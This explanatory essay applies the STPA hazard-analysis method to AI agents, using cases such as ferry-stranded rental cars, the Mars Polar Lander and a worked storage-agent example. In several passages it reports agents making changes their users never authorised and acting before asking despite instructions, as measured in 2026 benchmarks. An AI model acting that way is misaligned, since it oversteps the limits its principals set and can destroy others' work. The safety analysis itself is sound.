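# System-theoretic hazard analysis and the effects AI agents cannot see

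## Why can an honest agent miss the effects of its own actions?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Engineers who use it look for parts that could break, and also consider how machines, software, people and organisations direct one another and report back. Some researchers now apply STPA to AI agents because an agent can do what someone asked, truthfully report that it saw nothing go wrong, and still cause damage that it could not have detected from the information it had.

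Much simpler machines have the same problem. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe an accident involving car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers switched off their engines on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the device, and the cars would not start on arrival. They write that this brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

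Leveson and Thomas name no company, but a milder press account probably describes the same case. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in 2017 that three cars from ReachNow, BMW's car-sharing service, got stuck on ferries one Saturday evening. Two needed a tow and the third eventually drove off. In an earlier GeekWire story, a source described a customer who spent four hours on the Whidbey Island ferry because his wheels had locked.

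Leveson and Thomas ask their readers which component of the car failed, and the answer is that none did. The device detected whether the car was moving and whether the engine was running, and ReachNow also mentioned the doors. On a ferry, those readings are the same as when a thief tows the car away. The device had no way to represent a ferry, so better sensors of the same kind would not have helped. Every line in a log of that evening would have been accurate: car moving, engine off, car disabled.

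### Agents, tools and effects

An agent is an AI model running in software that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps. It acts through tools, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines as programs that the model can call for specific tasks, such as fetching a web page. The program's response goes back into the conversation, and the model then picks its next step. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail in their environments, describes agents as using tools both to gather information and to change their surroundings. Apart from its training and instructions, an agent learns about its environment only from what its tools return.

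A side effect is anything an action causes beyond its purpose. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) calls a side effect negative when people do not want it. One of its examples is a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. Full speed is the best choice if the car's software measures only travel time, and its model of the road does not include wet pedestrians. The soaking is therefore an unrepresented effect, a consequence that depends on something missing from the agent's model of its situation, so the agent can neither predict nor report it.

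It is easy to lump this together with other failures that look the same from outside. Suppose someone asks an agent to update a program on a server, and the agent restarts the server to do it. The restart destroys a calculation that another team had left running overnight. The agent reports that the update went through and did no harm. Here are some ways this could have come about:

- The agent's account on the server does not show other people's work, and neither its instructions nor any file it read mentioned a second team.
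- The agent saw the calculation in a list of running processes, but predicted that it would save its progress and resume after the restart.
- The agent expected the calculation to be lost and left this out of its report.

Honesty training can help with a loss that the agent conceals, and better prediction can help with one that it misjudges. Neither helps with the loss of another team's calculation that the agent had no way of seeing, and only that loss is an unrepresented effect. The boundary is a bit fuzzy in practice, because an agent that didn't see the other team's work might have found it by running one more command.

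Misreading what someone wants is a different problem. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant can predict that the files will be deleted, but it misunderstands the request.

### General understanding and local facts

"Cannot represent" was literally true of the anti-theft device, because its designers had given it no way to encode a ferry. The phrase needs more care when applied to agents built on language models. If asked what a restart does to an unsaved calculation, a current model will very probably answer correctly. It could probably work out the ferry problem too, if someone described the device and the crossing. These models have at least a rough understanding of almost any effect that a person can put into words.

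Language-model agents often lack local facts, such as whether a server has a second user, whether a file feeds another department's invoices, or whether a machine that looks like a test copy is somebody's live system. So when people say that an agent cannot represent an effect, they usually mean that nobody told it the relevant fact and its tools do not show it.

More capable models should partly close the gap, because they may notice traces of other users, run extra checks or ask before they restart anything. But better reasoning can't reveal whether a second team exists if the agent's instructions and tool responses are identical either way. Chance aside, the agent will behave the same in both cases, so it can't choose to wait only on the servers where a restart would affect another team. It could wait before every restart, but that takes time and may annoy the people who asked for the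 update.

### Why penalties computed by the agent do not solve this

Before language-model agents were common, researchers tried to make agents avoid side effects without listing them one by one. The best-known attempts are in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from A to B quickly with a vase in the way. If the reward counts only speed, the agent breaks the vase. Banning all irreversible actions would be too strict, because it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

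Their answer was to subtract a penalty from the reward for the task, $r$:

$$r - \beta \cdot d(c; b)$$

Here $c$ is the current state of the world, $b$ is a baseline state (roughly, how things would stand if the agent had done nothing), and $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. Breaking the eggs is worth the penalty because the omelette earns a large reward. Breaking the vase saves only a few steps, so the agent goes round. The penalty itself, which they call relative reachability, is

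$$d(c; b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b; s) - R(c; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all possible states and $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$. In the simplest version $R$ is the highest probability of ever getting there, which in a world without chance is either 1 or 0. (Another version discounts states that take more steps to reach.) The formula goes through every state, checks whether it has become harder to reach than under inaction, and averages the losses. The maximum with zero means that states which have become easier to reach do not cancel the losses out.

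This worked in small grid-shaped test worlds. In one, an agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal. Without a penalty, it took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where it stayed permanently. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could be moved back.

To apply the formula to the server, we can describe the world by two variables, the program's version (old or new) and the other team's results (intact or lost). A patient restart and an immediate restart can each change the version in either direction. The patient restart waits for running work to finish, while the immediate one destroys it, and lost results can't be recovered.

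The baseline is (old, intact), from which all four combinations are reachable. After an immediate restart the world is at (new, lost), and both combinations with intact results are out of reach. Without discounting, the penalty is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 0}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A patient restart leads to (new, intact), from which the agent can still reach all four states, so the penalty is 0. If $\beta$ is large enough, the agent waits.

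If the agent's description of the world leaves out the results, (old, intact) and (old, lost) become a single state, "old", because they differ only in a variable the agent does not have. The same goes for "new". The agent can get from "old" to "new" and back, so the penalty is $(0 + 0)/2 = 0$ for both kinds of restart. The agent picks the immediate restart because it is faster. Raising $\beta$ changes nothing, because it multiplies zero. Discounting does not help either, because it adds the same small penalty to both restarts for changing the version.

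Relative reachability shares this limit with every penalty that an agent computes purely from its own description of the world. If the description does not distinguish two outcomes, the penalty is the same for both. In their survey of the field, Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that several methods of this type assume the agent's description is good enough to calculate the deviation. These include a successor to relative reachability that measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

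Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent the full state of its world at every step and never claimed to handle hidden variables. They also acknowledged that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds, since they had to compute reachability between all pairs of states and use a simulator for the baseline. Their paper is best read as a clear early statement of what a general penalty would need.

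Two of the approaches in the survey can handle effects the agent can't observe, and in both the missing knowledge comes from a person. In one, people give feedback that marks certain actions as harmful, and the agent learns to avoid them without observing the damage. In the other, a person rearranges the surroundings so that the agent does less harm, though it remains unaware of the harm.

### Recent evidence from language-model agents

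Work on language-model agents has mostly moved from penalties to instructions and tests. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A later OpenAI explanation describes agents that fill in details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The instruction seems sensible, but an agent can follow it only for effects it has some reason to suspect.

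Two benchmarks from 2026 help to separate the failures. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, by researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and three other institutions, tested eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted every change the user had not authorised, such as a comment on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. I would not rely on either figure without looking at the ambiguous tasks.

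Every run on the 45 ambiguous tasks counts as a success because those tasks have no goal conditions. On the other 156 tasks, the share falls to 4.1%. Models made a change before asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks, although they were instructed to ask.

Every model in that benchmark received the complete contents of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system, so it had the relevant facts. These are therefore failures of judgement or of following instructions, and they would remain even if every local fact were available.

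In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) come much closer to studying unrepresented effects. They put agents to work in a copy of ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests, with more than 4,000 automatic rules and 55 active workflows running in the background. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. If the employee then holds more than three items, one workflow lowers his security clearance by a level, which triggers another workflow that takes away any item requiring a higher clearance. The agent receives only messages that its tool calls succeeded.

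The researchers then tested agents on 50 long tasks, giving them either the ordinary tool responses or those responses plus a log of every change in the database. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed without breaking a constraint.

| Model | Tool responses only | With the change log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% |
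| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% |

The same agents look far better if one ignores the constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 tasks (32%) when given only tool responses, but it completed just 2 of those without violating a constraint.

The numbers are small (GPT-5.1's sevenfold improvement is a rise from one task to seven), and all four models have since had successors. But the models were the same in both columns and only their information differed, so the results are fairly direct evidence that missing facts cause some of the failures. They don't cause all of them, since even the best agent with the log failed on 70% of tasks. The log also arrives only after each change, so an agent can use it to notice damage and plan around it, but the workflows stay hidden and the agent still can't foresee the effects of its first bad step.

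Gupta and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the models suffer from "dynamics blindness", partly because they predicted database changes with less than 30% accuracy. The low accuracy is weaker evidence, because nobody had shown the models the rules and a capable new employee probably couldn't have guessed them either. The researchers also attribute 73.5% of errors to confusion between readable names and internal identifiers, which has little to do with hidden effects. More practically, they observe that real companies often cannot give agents such logs, because the logs are slow, expensive and open only to privileged accounts.

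### Looking from outside the agent

In most of these cases, somebody had the missing fact. The other team knew about its overnight calculation, and the administrators who wrote the workflows knew what would trigger them. ReachNow told its customers that ferries were one of the most popular ways for members to get out of town at weekends, so the company knew where its cars went, but the device in the car could not use that knowledge.

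Hazard analysis is an organised search for such combinations before they do damage. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, work out which conditions could lead to them, and turn the findings into design requirements. Traditional techniques mostly cover how each part might fail and how likely that is. Leveson and Thomas argue that this misses accidents like the one on the ferries, in which every part works as it should but the parts interact in a harmful way. STPA therefore covers software and human operators as well as hardware.

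An analyst outside the agent can ask who else uses the server and compare the answer with the agent's process model. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) describes a process model as the beliefs a controller forms from feedback and other information. The analyst can do this even if the agent's model leaves out another team that uses the server. Someone has to discover that team and then change the restart tool, the agent's instructions or the team's habits.

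But having the fact somewhere in the organisation is not enough. ReachNow had an anti-theft device in its cars and customers who took those cars on ferries, and apparently nobody connected the two before that weekend in 2017. Three years later, GeekWire reported that a car from GIG, another car-sharing firm with an anti-theft mechanism, had been stuck on a Washington ferry. According to a deckhand, the driver made the 20-minute crossing three times while on the phone to customer service, trying to get the car restarted.

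## How do accidents happen when every part works as intended?

In older methods of hazard analysis, analysts split a system into components, study each one separately and combine the results. This approach can easily miss cases like the ferry, but it works well for many properties. Engineers can find an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its parts. They can also calculate reliability from the parts. If a plant has two pumps and needs only one, and each breaks down on one day in a thousand, both will break down on the same day about once in a million days, as long as the breakdowns are independent.

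In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team considers deviations instead of failures, and might ask what would happen if the flow in a pipe were higher than intended.

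All three treat an accident as a chain of events. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and flying fragments injure someone. An engineer can break this chain at any link, for instance by making the walls thicker or putting up a barrier.

Leveson and Thomas list four assumptions behind the approach:

- Each component works independently of the others, and each event is independent of all but its immediate neighbours in the chain.
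- A component behaves the same on its own as it does inside the system.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
- Analysts can examine interactions two at a time and combine the results.

The assumption that failures are independent can be wrong even when only hardware is involved. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had expected a cell to vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had valves to direct smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them.

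People often behave differently once they are part of a system. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator's software left this out, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Testing the pedals alone or the pilots in a real aircraft would not have revealed the problem.

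Calculating probabilities also requires assuming that failures are random events with a stable pattern. Leveson and Thomas say that neither software nor people satisfy this assumption. A bearing wears out at an unpredictable moment, but engineers can estimate a failure rate by testing many bearings. Software with a wrong rule does the wrong thing whenever the rule applies, so the risk depends on how often a situation arises that its designers probably never considered. People depart from instructions for reasons rather than at random. Leveson notes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that operators do so even in nuclear power plants, usually because of workload and time pressure. Following every rule to the letter can be so disruptive that workers do it as an alternative to striking.

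Language-model agents are partly random, so one can measure their error rate on a set of tasks. But that rate may not hold for other tasks, and a second copy of the same model is a poor backup if it tends to make the same mistakes. Using truly different software as the backup doesn't guarantee safety either. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, so that one could cover for errors in the other. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the code that managed the two versions.

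These criticisms don't make the older methods useless. Leveson and Thomas accept that the methods' assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical systems of the past. Leveson's later article, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, calls the assumptions about causes "no longer complete" rather than wrong.

### A reactor that followed its instructions

In her 2004 paper, Leveson retells an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave its controls as they were. When a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox, the computer had just added catalyst and was still increasing the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The water stayed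 at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve released the contents into the air.

The sensor, the computer and the relief valve all worked as intended. Freezing the controls is a reasonable response to many faults because it gives people time to investigate. It was dangerous here only because a reaction had just started.

Leveson's remedy is a rule that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow. She turns this into a requirement that the software always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. But a trickle of water would satisfy the rule, and the accident involved too little water rather than none, so to work, the rule would also have to specify how much water must flow.

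### Safety as a control problem

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a general account of accidents around rules like this one and called it STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In the book-length version, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she recalls becoming discouraged around 2000 because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She concluded that their assumptions about causes were inadequate for the systems they were building.

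STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, meaning it arises from how parts interact. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing the valve alone. Its safety depends on what flows through it and what the rest of the plant does when it closes, so a valve that is safe in one plant can be dangerous in another.

The basic unit of STAMP is the safety constraint, a condition that must hold to prevent a hazard. An accident happens when the design, the operators or the organisation do not adequately enforce such a constraint. This explanation also applies to accidents in which a part fails. The space shuttle Challenger was lost after a ring failed to seal a joint against hot gas. Leveson describes this as the design not enforcing a constraint. She then asks why the shuttle programme chose that design and why its managers did not act on erosion of the rings in earlier flights or on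 engineers' worries about cold weather.

Control in this sense involves people and institutions as well as the machine. In Leveson's American example, Congress passes laws, regulators set standards, companies decide on safety policies and budgets, managers give work instructions, and operators and software run the equipment. Each level constrains the one below and needs reports from it to check whether the constraints hold. She draws one such hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, because developers need to hear when their assumptions stop being true. The designers of early implanted pacemakers assumed patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming. Doctors later used the devices in children, and the original safety analysis no longer matched how they were used.

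STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and analysts need methods to apply it. They use STPA to look for hazards in advance. After an accident, they can use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to work out which constraints did not hold and why the existing controls did not enforce them.

### One control loop, piece by piece

A thermostat heating a room illustrates every part of a control loop. The thermostat is the controller, and its control algorithm is the rule it follows, such as switching the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Its process model is its representation of the room, here little more than the current temperature and a built-in assumption that heating will raise it.

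When the rule calls for heat, the thermostat sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve on the boiler. The actuator changes the controlled process, which is the temperature of the room. A sensor measures that temperature and sends the reading back to the thermostat as feedback, which updates the process model. The sensor has to keep measuring because open windows and sunshine also change the temperature.

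Leveson takes four conditions for control from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, contain or be a model of the system, and be able to find out the system's state. The thermostat meets all four until someone puts a lamp beside it. The sensor then correctly measures the warm air around the lamp, but the thermostat can no longer observe the rest of the room. Its process model wrongly represents the room as warm, and the room gets cold.

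Leveson describes similar accidents in industrial plants. Operators sent a command to open a valve and their display showed it as open, but the display was wired to show only whether power had reached the valve. Gupta and colleagues' agents in ServiceNow faced much the same problem.

A person who supervises an automatic controller needs a model of both the process and the controller. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali in Colombia wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled R. The pilot typed R into the flight computer, which used that letter for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The computer turned the aircraft towards the mountains, where it crashed. The pilots knew where they wanted to go but did not understand how the computer labelled beacons.

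Process models always leave things out. Leveson asks only that they be complete enough for a controller to use them without violating a safety constraint. By this standard, an agent can safely know nothing about a server's other users if it can't harm their work.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in December 1999, and the most likely explanation involves a false entry in a process model. The lander was to slow down using the atmosphere, a parachute and finally its descent engines. According to Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, the key constraint was that the engines must stay on until the lander reached the surface. They also had to stop very soon afterwards, because the lander could overturn if the thrust continued for more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.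 The software therefore stopped the engines as soon as the first of three legs signalled contact.

| Part of the loop | On the lander | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Magnetic sensors in the legs | Gave a brief signal when the legs unfolded |
| Feedback | Touchdown signal | Reached the software while the lander was in the air |
| Process model | In flight or landed | Changed to "landed", which was false |
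| Control algorithm | Stop the engines after landing | Gave the right response for a landed spacecraft |
| Command and actuator | Shutdown order to the engines | The engines stopped |
| Controlled process | The descent | The lander fell from about 40 metres |

The software picked up the false signal because its engineers had it start reading the sensors early, to spread the processor's work more evenly. It began acting on the readings at 40 metres. Dr. Dobb's puts the impact speed at 22 metres per second, about 50 miles per hour.

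The engineers knew about the false signals. Leveson and Thomas say the software requirements did not mention them, while Dr. Dobb's reports that a requirement to ignore them existed but did not describe them, so the software designers did not account for them properly. Either way, the programmers had no usable instruction to discard touchdown signals generated before the lander was close to the ground. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) also records that the test plans did not require checking that the software could handle brief false signals, and that the team did not repeat the full leg deployment test after correcting the wiring.

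The software probably had enough information to detect the contradiction. It began using the leg sensors at an altitude of 40 metres, so at that moment it had both an altitude and a touchdown signal, but apparently no rule required the two to agree. Such a check would have been harder closer to the ground. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory responsible for the mission, explains that the radar did not work below about 40 metres. Its designers had used a single antenna for sending and receiving to save money and weight, and the time needed to switch between the two set the minimum altitude. JPL notes that the earlier Mars Pathfinder had two antennas and could measure its height all the way down.

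This account is a reconstruction because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent, which left the engineers on Earth without feedback as well. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board found "compelling evidence" of an early shutdown but could not rule out other causes, such as an unsuitable landing site.

An analysis that stopped at the leg sensors would have missed problems further up the hierarchy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, engineers at the contractor Lockheed Martin worked 80 hours a week or more and still did not test the software enough, while JPL's managers believed no cost increase was allowed.

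### Does "inadequate control" explain anything?

After any accident, an investigator can name a condition that should have held and did not, call it a constraint, and conclude that control was inadequate. STAMP can therefore explain any accident after the fact, but it predicts nothing because it rules nothing out. Leveson and Thomas write that it omits no causes, which they mean as a strength.

Leveson has made a similar complaint about MORT, a rival method that gives accident investigators a checklist of hundreds of questions, such as whether supervisors had enough training. She argues in her working paper on socio-technical risk that the questions are usable because they are so general, but that their generality also limits their value.

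The best reply in her work is that "inadequate control" is only the start of an analysis. Her 2004 paper sorts control flaws by where they arise. A controller may give a bad command because nobody identified the hazard, because its algorithm or process model is wrong, or because it did not coordinate with another controller. A good command may never take effect, and feedback may be missing, late or false. An investigator who works through this list has to make specific claims that could turn out to be wrong. If someone recovered the Polar Lander's memory and found no false touchdown signal in it, that would refute the account in the table, but not the general claim that control was inadequate.

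The classification also discourages investigators from stopping too early. For the Cali crash, Leveson lists seven explanations of why the pilot typed R, from the crew skipping a check to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fits the events, so an investigator's choice of one may mostly reflect whom they want to blame. The STAMP analysis kept all seven and placed them at different levels of control.

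This seems to me a good reason to use STAMP as a guide to asking questions, but weak support for it as a theory of why accidents happen. Leveson mostly claims the former, since her stated hypothesis is that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. Her early evidence for that is thin, because she and her colleagues applied STAMP to several known accidents and judged their own models more complete than the causes in the official reports. Stronger evidence would be analysts using STPA to find hazards before anyone knew the outcome.

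### Perrow's doubt about foresight

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have accidents that people can neither foresee nor prevent. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that people do not expect or cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part spreads rapidly to others, leaving little time to step in. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems with both properties where an accident would be extremely serious.

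Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but reject his conclusion. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. They can also protect people without predicting every cause of an accident, just as lifeboats help passengers regardless of why the ship sank.

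This convinces me that engineers can reduce the risk, but not that they can always reduce it enough. Dulac and colleagues concede that analysts usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, and that complex, tightly coupled designs often exist because they are more capable or efficient. The space shuttle had just over 4,000 highly critical components and flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that NASA had not fully resolved. Dulac and colleagues also say that engineers alone can't decide how much risk is acceptable, which is compatible with Perrow's answer that some systems are not worth building.

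The Polar Lander shows that designers can guard against some failures without foreseeing their causes. A rule to discard every touchdown signal received above 40 metres would have blocked false signals at those heights, whether they came from the unfolding legs, faulty wiring or a cause nobody had thought of. The lander would still have been vulnerable to a false signal at 20 metres, where the radar no longer worked and the software had to rely on the legs.

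## How is a System-Theoretic Process Analysis carried out?

An STPA has four steps. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, model who controls what, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out why such commands might occur. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting while the system is still only a concept, because changes cost less at that stage, but the same steps work on a finished design. Analysts can also revise earlier steps, since they often find something later that they had missed.

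An invented example illustrates the steps. A company lets an AI agent manage its cloud storage, which is divided into volumes. A volume is roughly equivalent to a hard disk that programs can connect to. When space runs low, the agent deletes volumes to free some. It consults an inventory that lists each volume's size and the running services attached to it. One volume holds records that the finance team reads once a quarter for an audit. Between audits no service is attached to the volume, and the inventory doesn't mention the finance team. The agent deletes the volume and truthfully reports that the deletion affected no listed service.

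Suppose that analysts had examined the design before the company switched the agent on.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and the boundary

A loss involves something that stakeholders value, and can be anything they find unacceptable, from a death to a damaged reputation. To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning every answer into a loss. For the storage agent, the list might be:

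- L-1: Loss of business records
- L-2: Interruption of services that customers use
- L-3: Leak of sensitive information

Analysts should describe a loss without naming a component or a cause. "The agent deletes business records" would be a poor entry because records can disappear in other ways, and the wording would focus the analysts on the agent before they had considered anything else.

Next, the analysts draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction, so the analysts must choose where it ends. Their rule is that the boundary should include the parts that the designers have some control over. For example, people near a nuclear power plant could die if the plant releases radioactive material, a city is close by, and the wind blows towards it. The plant's engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can do something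 about the release. The release is therefore the hazard to analyse, and the wind is outside the system boundary.

By this rule, the storage system includes the agent, its tools, the inventory, the backups and the platform team that runs them. It also includes the finance team, at least to the extent that the company can ask its teams to register the data they use. The outside auditor and the legal deadline for the audit are part of the surroundings. The boundary depends on whose designers do the analysis, though. The developer of the underlying AI model controls neither the inventory nor the finance team, so its analysts would draw a much smaller boundary. They could still assume that someone might need the data, but they couldn't fix the company's inventory.

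A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. Leveson and Thomas give a form for writing one:

$$\text{Hazard} = \text{System} + \text{Unsafe condition} + \text{Link to losses}$$

The storage system could have these hazards, with the linked losses in brackets:

- H-1: The storage system cannot recover data that somebody needs [L-1, L-2]
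- H-2: The storage system has no room for data that a service needs to write [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: The storage system gives people access to data they have no right to see [L-3]

A hazard does not have to cause a loss every time. H-2 counts as a hazard because a service with no room to write could drop customers' orders at a busy hour, even though it may get through a quiet night without trouble.

Some statements do not belong on the list of hazards. "A volume no longer exists" describes a state the agent must bring about to do its job. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about an aircraft in flight. Flight could lead to a loss, but people build aircraft to fly. "The inventory is incomplete" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it belongs in step 4. "The storage system is in an unsafe state" is circular, because the hazards are supposed to define what "unsafe" means. Leveson and Thomas also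 advise combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the storage system must be able to recover any data that somebody needs. A constraint can also specify what must happen if prevention fails. For example, if needed data become unrecoverable, the company must find out and limit the damage. The storage agent's design meets this second constraint poorly, because the finance team would notice the loss only at its next audit. Neither constraint includes a solution such as nightly backups. Leveson and Thomas think it is too early to choose one, since engineers who do so now may overlook a better one.

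### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is a model of the system made up of feedback control loops. In its diagram, authority runs from top to bottom, with downward arrows for commands and upward arrows for feedback. Other exchanges of information usually run sideways.

The platform team is at the top of the storage agent's control structure. It gives the agent instructions and permissions, and the agent reports back. The agent can send the storage service three commands: delete a volume, resize it, and change who has permission to use it. The storage service returns confirmations and usage figures, and the agent can look things up in the inventory. The agent is therefore the controlled process in its loop with the platform team and the controller in its loop with the storage service.

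An arrow means only that a command can be sent. The receiver may not obey it, and feedback may be late, missing or inaccurate. The analysts look for such problems in the later steps.

The finance team is hard to place because it reads the volume but gives the agent no commands and gets no reports from it. Its connection to the volume is a sideways flow of data, which an analyst who drew only commands and feedback could easily leave out.

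Leveson and Thomas describe how to work out which feedback a controller needs. Analysts list the controller's responsibilities, then ask what information it needs to carry them out and where that information could come from. In their running example, a computer controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. One of its responsibilities is to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it must detect when the aircraft is skidding, which it could do from the speed of the wheels. The same exercise for the storage agent looks like this.

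| Responsibility | What the agent must know | Source in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Free space before it runs out | How full the storage is | Usage figures |
| Keep volumes that running services need | Which services are attached | Inventory |
| Keep volumes that anybody else needs | Who else depends on the data | None |
| Check for a copy before deleting needed data | Whether the copy can be restored | Backup records |

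The empty source in the third row is the flaw that will cause the finance team to lose its records. Leveson and Thomas say that merely drawing a control structure can make flaws like this obvious, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose safe commands. This one is obvious only because somebody wrote down the third responsibility. An analyst who had written "keep volumes that are in use", and taken "in use" to mean that a service is attached, would have found a source for every row.

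### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case surroundings. There are four ways for this to happen:

- The controller does not give the command.
- The controller gives the command.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

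With three commands, the analysts have 12 cells to examine. One cell can hold several unsafe control actions or none.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Agent keeps unneeded volumes when storage is nearly full [H-2] | Agent deletes a volume when somebody needs its data and no recoverable copy exists [H-1] | Agent deletes a volume before its backup has finished [H-1] | Not applicable |
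| Resize | Agent does not enlarge a volume that a service has nearly filled [H-2] | Agent shrinks a volume to less than the size of its data [H-1] | Agent shrinks a volume before moving its contents elsewhere [H-1] | To check: can the agent interrupt a resize? |
| Change permissions | Agent does not withdraw access from someone who has left the company [H-3] | Agent opens salary records to all staff [H-3] | Agent opens a volume before somebody has removed the sensitive files [H-3] | Agent leaves temporary access in place after the work has ended [H-3] |

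The last column applies only to commands that have a duration. A deletion happens once, so the column doesn't apply to it, but it does apply to temporary access if the agent grants it with a single command that stays in force. If the design instead has separate commands for granting and withdrawing access, the same problem appears in another column, as withdrawing access too late. Leveson and Thomas show this with the aircraft brakes and conclude that the analysis covers the same issues either way.

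They also call the four categories provably complete. This is plausible, because a command is either given or not, and if it is given, its content, timing or duration may be wrong. But complete categories don't guarantee that the analysts have thought of every situation in which the command could do harm.

A full entry has five parts: the source, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. They appear in that order in "the agent gives the delete command when somebody needs the data and no recoverable copy exists [H-1]". The context matters most, because engineers would not include a command in the design if it were always unsafe. It is also easy to get wrong. For example, "The agent deletes a volume, resulting in lost records" describes an outcome, so engineers cannot tell from it when the agent should not delete the volume.

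A subtler mistake is to write that the agent deletes a volume "when it wrongly believes that nobody needs the data". Leveson and Thomas insist that the context state the true condition and leave the controller's beliefs for step 4. This rule matters a lot for unrepresented effects. The finance team needs the volume even if the agent's process model doesn't include the team, so the analysts can write down an unsafe deletion that the agent cannot recognise.

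Analysts also keep an entry when a safeguard already exists. Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry for an agent losing needed data even if the company makes backups, since a backup might fail or be too old, and nobody would want the agent to rely on it anyway. The analysts treat people the same way as the agent, so the platform team's failure to withdraw a permission, for instance, gets its own entry in that team's table.

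Each entry then becomes a constraint on the controller. For example, the agent must not delete a volume when somebody needs its data and no recoverable copy exists. The agent can't reliably follow this constraint in the current design.

### A table of contexts for the delete command

The weak point of step 3 is that analysts have to think of the contexts. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, described the earlier practice as ad hoc and tried to make it systematic. He writes an unsafe control action (his term is "hazardous") as a combination of four elements:

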